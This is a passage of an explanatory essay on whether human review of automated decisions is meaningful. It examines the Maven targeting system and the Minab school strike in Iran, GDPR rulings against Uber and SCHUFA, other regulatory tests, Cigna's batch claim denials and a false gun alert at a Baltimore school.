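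Later accounts have added to the concern but have not resolved the dispute. Human Rights Watch warned in September 2024 that Israeli digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. This criticism is about what went into the tools, so it would apply even if officers had spent an hour reviewing each target.

### What Maven does between detection and strike

The United States used a broader system, the Maven Smart System, in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The program, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines intelligence, maps and strike planning. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain how it works in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drawing on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

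| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds possible targets in drone or satellite images and puts a yellow box round them | Can view the same images |
| Correlation | Puts drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map; language models look for patterns over time | Moves between sources and asks questions in ordinary language |
| Classification | Labels the object | Reviews and validates the label |
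| Planning | Proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Selects a target and compares the options |
| Strike | Provides the controls for issuing the order | Orders the strike |
| Aftermath | Shows the effects through drones and other sensors | Monitors the result |

Maven keeps a person in the loop, so it probably would not need senior review under Directive 3000.09, and the definition from the UN talks may not cover it either. But the person who validates a label may be looking at the same image, in the same program, that the software used to produce the label. She can then catch an obvious mistake, but she cannot discover anything missing from the image and the linked records.

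US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had since grown significantly. This could give a reviewer more independent information, but several entries on her screen could repeat the same old mistake if they all come from one database.

According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Mande and Allen say that the system has improved dramatically since 2024. But even software that correctly identifies a building may have the wrong information about who uses it.

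Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested coordinates and ranked targets. A reviewer would need to check different things in each case, such as whether a summary left out a warning in a document or whether a ranking put a doubtful site at the top of the list.

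### One target every 86 seconds

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average gap between targets was:

86,400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about one every four minutes.

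It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to review each target on the first day, but the calculation does not show this. A factory can finish a car every minute even if each car takes a day to build, because people work on many cars at once. The average time that people could spend on each target depends on how many of them there were:

average review time per target = number of reviewers × time each spent reviewing ÷ number of targets

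If 20 people reviewed 1,000 targets for 24 hours without a break, they could give each target about 29 minutes of one person's attention, compared with 48 person-hours if 2,000 people did it. These team sizes come from a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting team matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Neither team size describes the staff who reviewed targets in Iran.

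Much of the work may also have happened before the war. American planners had compiled target lists for Iran over decades, and military lawyers had scrutinized them. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An average also doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target. They might have spent a day on a bunker where they expected to find Iran's leaders and ten seconds on a warehouse.

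If a single commander had approved every strike separately during those 24 hours, he would have had an average of 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. If he had instead approved a list the day before, nobody could tell from the pace of the strikes how carefully he had read it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 155 to more than 175.

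The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that found the building was once inside the base. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

An American intelligence analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that this information never reached the commanders because the analyst's digital tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still listed it as a naval facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies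 heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old. If so, they were taken in about 2019 and should already have shown the wall. A reviewer who saw only those images might have noticed nothing odd, because many military buildings have walls around them. She would have had to compare them with an image from before the wall was built to see that the site had changed.

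Evidence about the school was also public. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Someone checking the location on an ordinary map service might have discovered the school within minutes. If such a check takes ten minutes per target, 21 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, so the pace of the first day did not make this check impossible. However, some checks would find nothing, and public information about a military site can be wrong or deliberately misleading.

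Reviewers could therefore have had good reasons to refuse the target. Public accounts suggest that the people making the decision never learned of these reasons, and it is unclear whether anyone looked for them.

### Who or what caused the strike?

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that by 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

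Since then, people have mainly disagreed about how much Maven contributed. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that people had probably put on a list long before. If the human reviewers had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. In this account, more use of AI might have saved the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* similarly reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target.

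People involved in the military's internal review gave Bloomberg a different account in October, which EconoTimes summarises. They agreed that military records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but said that Maven then included the site in its recommendations for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

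These accounts agree on the old record and differ mainly on what happened next. Both could be right if Maven drew the site from a list that people had made. The staff would then have received a recommendation based on the same record they might use to check it. The recommendation would match the record even if the record was wrong, so the match would not be evidence that the record was right. An officer could still mistake it for confirmation, much as the radiologists in the automation bias experiment followed suggestions that the mammograms did not support.

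Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. That leaves open whether the software passed on an error from someone else's database. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier that does not know how its customer used a model can say how human control was supposed to work, but cannot confirm that it worked that way that day.

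David Petraeus, a retired American general, also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, since nobody has produced evidence that Maven launched anything by itself. But his remark concerns only who made the decision, and that person may have had an outdated label, a recommendation based on it and no reason to doubt either.

The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), it rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that American forces had deliberately targeted the building. The forces could have done so while believing it was still a naval facility. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission's investigators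 thought US forces had acted recklessly. A charge of recklessness depends largely on how well the forces checked the target, because a false belief is a much weaker excuse for people who could easily have corrected it.

### The state of the Pentagon inquiry

An early military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran, and its preliminary findings pointed to outdated targeting data. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The headline refers to a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

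On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the Secretary of Defense to name a release date by 26 October. By then, Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

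### Does speed leave more time for judgement?

Supporters of Project Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts can use the time they save to question what they see.

Whether they do so depends on how many targets their commanders want. Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours on each target, 97 of them on collecting data and three on analysis. Software cuts the collecting to 9.7 hours. If the team handles the same number of targets, it can spend up to 90 hours analysing each. But if its commanders want ten times as many targets, the team has ten hours for each, which leaves 18 minutes for analysis instead of three hours. If the software did almost all the collecting, the team could meet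 the higher demand and still spend longer on analysis than before.

These figures are invented, but CSIS does describe the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. The system may have given analysts more time per target, or the increase in targets may have left them with less. Nobody can say which happened without knowing how analysts spent their hours during the Iran campaign.

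Speed can also protect people. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The commander was talking about threats to American aircrews, but the same link could carry a warning that civilians had entered a target area. A pilot who received it in three seconds might be able to call off the attack. This helps only if somebody has the warning and sends it. At Minab, the analyst's note was already seven years old, and faster delivery would have helped only if the note had been connected to the system.

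Some experts therefore want to automate more of the checking as well as the search for targets. Software could compare every site on a list with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

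Critics think speed itself undermines human control. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that targets are legitimate. He expects design flaws to have outsized effects because one system combines so much of the intelligence. Lawfare adds that AI increases the number of targets each operator can engage, so a fault in the data can spread further before anyone finds it. Hudson argues that people are not exercising meaningful independent judgement if they see only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. His description would fit the Lavender officers if their account is accurate. Nobody has shown publicly that it fits the staff who reviewed Minab, who may have had days and still looked at the wrong record.

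Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Cukor's former superior on Project Maven, thinks commanders have no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence. He has also warned that people may come to rely too much on machines and cut their own review short. He said the military let its targeting skills decline over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A shortage of skilled reviewers would be a problem at any speed, but a bigger one with a long list of targets.

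### Which records would settle the matter

Investigators could answer many of these questions from records that the military ought to have. As of late November 2026, the public knew little about what those records contained.

| Record | What it could show | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry for the school, with all changes | Who last reviewed the site, and what they knew | Press accounts citing unnamed sources |
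| Maven's log for the site | Whether the system recommended it, and from what data | Bloomberg's account citing unnamed sources |
| Images and text shown to the reviewers | Whether they could have recognised a school | The reported age of the images, but not the screen itself |
| Times, names and files opened during review | How long people spent and whether they looked beyond the target file | No official release |
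| Requests for target vetting or image comparison | Whether anybody asked for an extra check | Unclear whether anyone asked |
| Targets that reviewers removed, with reasons | Whether the review ever changed the list | No official release |

Target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. The public does not know whether commanders ordered vetting and it missed a school with its own website, or whether they skipped the check best suited to finding the error. The answer matters because the two failures call for different remedies.

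Outsiders have the satellite images, the school's website, the UN mission's report and the military's totals for targets struck. These are good evidence that the school was recognisable and that the campaign was fast, but they provide very little information about what the reviewers saw or did.

The list of targets that reviewers removed could be particularly informative. If they removed schools and clinics elsewhere in Iran, they had the information and the power to refuse targets, and an investigator could ask why Minab was different. If they removed almost none of the more than 1,000 targets, that would be as hard to interpret as any other high agreement rate.

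## What courts and regulators count as real human involvement

The public may never learn what the reviewers of the Minab target saw on their screens. But a driver who loses his account, or a customer whose bank refuses her a loan, can sometimes go to court, where a judge has to decide whether a person really considered the case.

What counts as real human involvement matters because many civilian laws apply only without it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, protects people against certain decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green objects that a company could remove that protection by adding a token reviewer. Lawyers have also worried about this loophole, and Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

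### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

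An employee who takes part before a decision is made can take it outside Article 22 altogether. If an employee reviews a decision only after the person affected complains, the decision was still automated and the review is a safeguard. Earlier involvement is far more valuable to a company because it removes the need for an exception.

Europe's data protection regulators addressed this risk in guidelines they last revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

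The guidelines leave a lot open, so the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drafted a practical guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It concentrates on what a person can notice that a machine cannot. For example, an algorithm may treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. It may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, although his supervisor knows he was at the dentist. The guide asks organisations, "Do assessors have more information at their disposal than the algorithm?" and, if not, whether they can get it.

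A reviewer's authority to overrule an algorithm can also be weaker than it looks. In one of the guide's examples, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate nine for leadership based on a cover letter. She is free to reject the score, but she may start to doubt herself because she has only an impression to set against a precise number. In another example, human reviewers can change individual decisions, but an intermediary has told both them and the algorithm's designers not to decide in favour of insurance customers too often.

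The Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the final version of its guidance on human involvement in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect a reviewer's decision. The draft had said it was not a checklist, and no number of seconds or overrides makes a review meaningful. This is sensible because such numbers prove little by themselves, but it leaves companies unsure whether their reviewers would satisfy a judge.

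### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought the cases for members of a British drivers' union and a driver based in Portugal.

In one case, Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a description of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber sent each driver a message calling the decision final. Three of the messages did not specify what the driver had allegedly done.

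Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and internal protocols then required two members of its operational risk team to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming a fraud. Turner (2023) reports that the lower court accepted that humans were involved, but the appeal court overturned that finding.

Uber did not explain to the appeal court how its reviewers had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Because Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act",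 the court treated the three decisions as solely automated.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

An interview is fairly good evidence because it can give the reviewer information that the software never had. But it does not prove that anyone listened, and an employee could conduct one after making up her mind. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team did more than approve everything unread, but it did not find that the team had done so. This puts the burden of proof on Uber, as Green wants. Uber's protocols could not meet that burden because they described what the reviewers were supposed to do, not what they did.

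The finding also determined what the drivers could learn. People have a right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore had no right to an explanation of the algorithm, even though the algorithm had helped to end his work.

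Metikoš thinks this reading is understandable but too narrow, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human ultimately makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Under that approach, a company would gain much less by adding a human reviewer.

The court largely granted the other drivers' requests for information about how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. The companies had to disclose the factors involved and their general weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Trade secrets could justify withholding some details but not everything. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had not complied, a result the drivers' union, ADCU, reported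 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

### When a score is already the decision

In the Uber case, the machine and the reviewers belonged to the same company. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) faced a more awkward arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

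SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the estimates to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind its assessment and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

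The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law that could leave OQ without an explanation from either company. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain its score as an automated decision. The lender might have had to give an explanation, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether the score itself could count as the decision.

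The CJEU considered three conditions. First, there must be a "decision", which the judges read broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and the score clearly was, since a computer had produced it from personal data. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, it counted as the decision itself and was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied.

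The judges treated the score itself as the decision, made before any bank employee was involved. They therefore did not ask whether an employee had read OQ's file or had the authority to lend her the money, which is the kind of question on which Uber lost. If the bank drew strongly on the score, it would be an automated decision even if a competent and conscientious clerk was present.

The evidence for that reliance was rather thin. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took the claim of reliance from the Wiesbaden court's description. A high refusal rate does not prove reliance, because banks might have refused many of the same people anyway for low income or existing debts. To separate the two explanations, a court would need to compare similar applicants with different scores, or see what happened when a clerk wanted to lend to an applicant with a poor score. The CJEU did not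 need to do this, because national courts establish the facts. It also did not say how strongly a third party must draw on a score. "Almost all cases" is enough, but the judgment leaves unclear whether 70% would be.

On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied the court's reasoning beyond credit, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that help prepare other people's decisions, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. A document in the records of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, interprets the judgment to mean that human intervention is sufficient only if it is meaningful. This is a sound practical lesson, although the CJEU's argument concerned the weight given to the score, not the quality of the human review.

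The third condition still excludes many alerts. In advice published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024), the Dutch regulator wrote that almost any choice by a system that has consequences for a person is a "decision". But the extra time and trouble of a light, routine and expected check do not normally affect somebody significantly. Software that selects a traveller for a quick ticket check would probably fall outside Article 22, whether or not an inspector thought about the choice.

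### Later rulings, and the fine against Uber

In February 2025 the CJEU considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to their data. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's right against the agency's interest in secrecy.

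PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several national cases. In September 2025 Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring unlawful under Article 22. In November a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

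That same month the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first.

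Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies included human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber and the regulator could both be partly right, because a policy may provide for human review after a suspension that no human approved. But a driver suspended on Monday and reinstated on Friday has lost four days' income because of an automated decision. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

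Drivers are also testing how much of ordinary work Article 22 covers. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* describes a collective action claiming that Uber breaks the rule each time its software sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses who gets the trip. No company could have a person consider every such choice, so if the claim succeeds, Uber will have to qualify for one of the exceptions or change its system.

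The wording of Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft from the EU's member states appeared to drop this change.

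### Tests in Britain, California and the AI Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, allow companies to make most significant decisions by machine. Companies must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British company therefore has less to gain from a token reviewer than a French one does, because there is usually no ban to avoid. But people could still lose the safeguards if the token reviewer's involvement made the decision count as human.

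Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The British regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), which predates the Act, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. A high agreement rate is therefore a reason to ask for better evidence, though it doesn't prove rubber-stamping by itself.

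California's privacy agency has written the most specific definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in finance, housing, education, employment and health care. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A manager who can reject a hiring score but does not know what it measures would fail this test, as would an expert who understands the score but ignores other relevant information.

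A business whose reviewers don't meet the standard for human involvement must notify people before it uses the technology, explain it to them on request and usually let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The weakness of the Californian rules is that the business itself first assesses whether its reviewers are really involved. If it decides they are, it need not notify anyone, so the people affected may not know there is anything to challenge. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide, which would have included many scores of the kind at issue in SCHUFA, but the agency dropped that part.

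The EU's AI Act largely avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a human is involved. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or choosing job applicants, and requires human oversight of them, so a company usually cannot escape the Act by adding a reviewer. Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people.

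Article 14 sets out what the system must enable that reviewer to do. Companies that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Test | What the reviewer must know | What she must do | What she must be able to change | What proof the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Consider all relevant data | The decision | It must be able to demonstrate compliance, and should record the degree and stage of human involvement when it assesses the system's impact |
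| British guidance | How to interpret the recommendation | Weigh it against all the input data and other factors | The decision, against the recommendation | Evidence of genuine assessment, including how often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision | The definition requires no record of individual reviews |
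| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, how to read its output, and the danger of automation bias | Monitor the system | Whether to use it, disregard or reverse its output, or stop it | Technical documents on the oversight measures, and automatic logs |

All four tests require power over the outcome and some understanding of the machine. None sets a minimum time for each case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 is also weaker than it looks, because much of it concerns what the system must enable people to do. A well-designed screen in front of someone who is not paying attention could satisfy both Article 14 and the UN wording of September 2026, although the company would still have to choose a competent person.

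The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must identify them. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

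A second reviewer helps more when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if both are looking at the same blurred photograph and the same confident score, the faces that fool one will tend to fool the other, and the share could stay close to 40%. Requiring them to check "separately" should at least prevent the second reviewer from copying the first. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more true matches. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, about 19% will fail to get both confirmations.

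These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Under the agreement, the duties will apply to the listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027. Until then, Europeans who want to challenge a token reviewer will mostly have to rely on Article 22.

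### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done. Patients in a dispute with the American health insurer Cigna have tried to use the company's own figures to show that its reviewers could have done almost nothing.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by the news organisations The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, describes a system called PxDx. It flags claims where the test or procedure code and the patient's diagnosis do not match Cigna's list. A company doctor then signs the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

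An average can hide a lot, as it does with the pace of air strikes. But this one measures the doctors' own time, so it limits how much careful reading they can have done:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

If properly reviewing a patient's file takes five minutes, the doctors could review only 1,200 files in 100 hours, or 0.4% of the claims. So for almost all the claims, they cannot have read the medical records.

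Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and helped pay doctors faster, and that the claims were mostly for common, fairly cheap tests. It also said the review did not deny anybody care, because it took place after treatment, though a patient could still be left with a bill.

This answer is better than it may seem. If a plan does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, and the codes are correct, there may be nothing in the patient's file that would change the result. Cigna's doctors would then have exercised their judgement when they drew up the list. Defenders of authorisation make a similar argument about weapons. The speed of the denials matters only if someone was supposed to consider each patient.

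In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in a California federal court in July 2023, the patients argue that state law required a thorough and fair investigation of each claim, and that their plans left decisions about medical necessity to a doctor. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna's use of PxDx conflicted with plan terms that gave those decisions to a medical director. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors had spent on the claims or whether the claims should have been paid.

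## Does the reviewer's decision control what happens next?

The legal tests of human involvement all include whether a reviewer has the authority to change a decision. But a reviewer can have that authority and use it correctly without affecting what happens next. On 20 October 2025, safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly cancelled an alert about a gun at Kenwood High School. Seventeen minutes later, armed police arrived at the school and handcuffed a student who had been eating Doritos.

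### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside the school with friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. Omnilert, the weapons detection system connected to the county's school cameras, flagged the object in his hand as a possible gun. The students' later lawsuit claims that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools published a timeline of what followed:

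| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Issued the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

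In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen describes "like eight cop cars" and officers pointing guns at him. They told him to kneel and handcuffed him. The lawsuit alleges they handcuffed and searched all four teenagers in the group.

The train driver at Ladbroke Grove probably acknowledged his last warning without understanding it. The staff who reviewed the Kenwood alert understood it and made the right decision within two minutes, but their decision didn't stop the police from coming.

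According to the school system's timeline, nobody took further action in the Omnilert system after the cancellation. The conversations that brought the police took place outside it, so an auditor who read only the Omnilert log would have found a false alarm, a correct override and a fast response, which would look like nearly ideal human review.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints. Its report found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The Baltimore Banner covered the report in November 2025. Since a police facilitator had also helped cancel the alert, people in both organisations knew there was no threat well before the first officer set out.

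The principal read the alert in a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that zooming in on the student's hand could cause someone to overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text message. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds. Examining the image closely may have made it easier for the principal to miss the message that other people had already dismissed the alert.

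The school system told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before Omnilert went live. The inspector general could not verify this because the school system provided no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. An investigator who thought authorisation was enough would ask for training records early on, but here they would not have settled even the limited question of authorisation.

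The report also gave figures for how often alerts mattered. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 alerts reached the schools, and fewer than four of those needed a police response:

10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4

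Matthews points out that this does not make the software wrong 99% of the time, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But the 1% is the relevant figure for a principal deciding whether to call the police. An unreviewed alert was a good reason to ask the safety office what it had found but a poor reason to send armed officers, and a cancelled alert was a worse reason to send them.

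### Did the process work as designed?

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting administrators and safety officers, who then worked to verify the threat. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports both statements.

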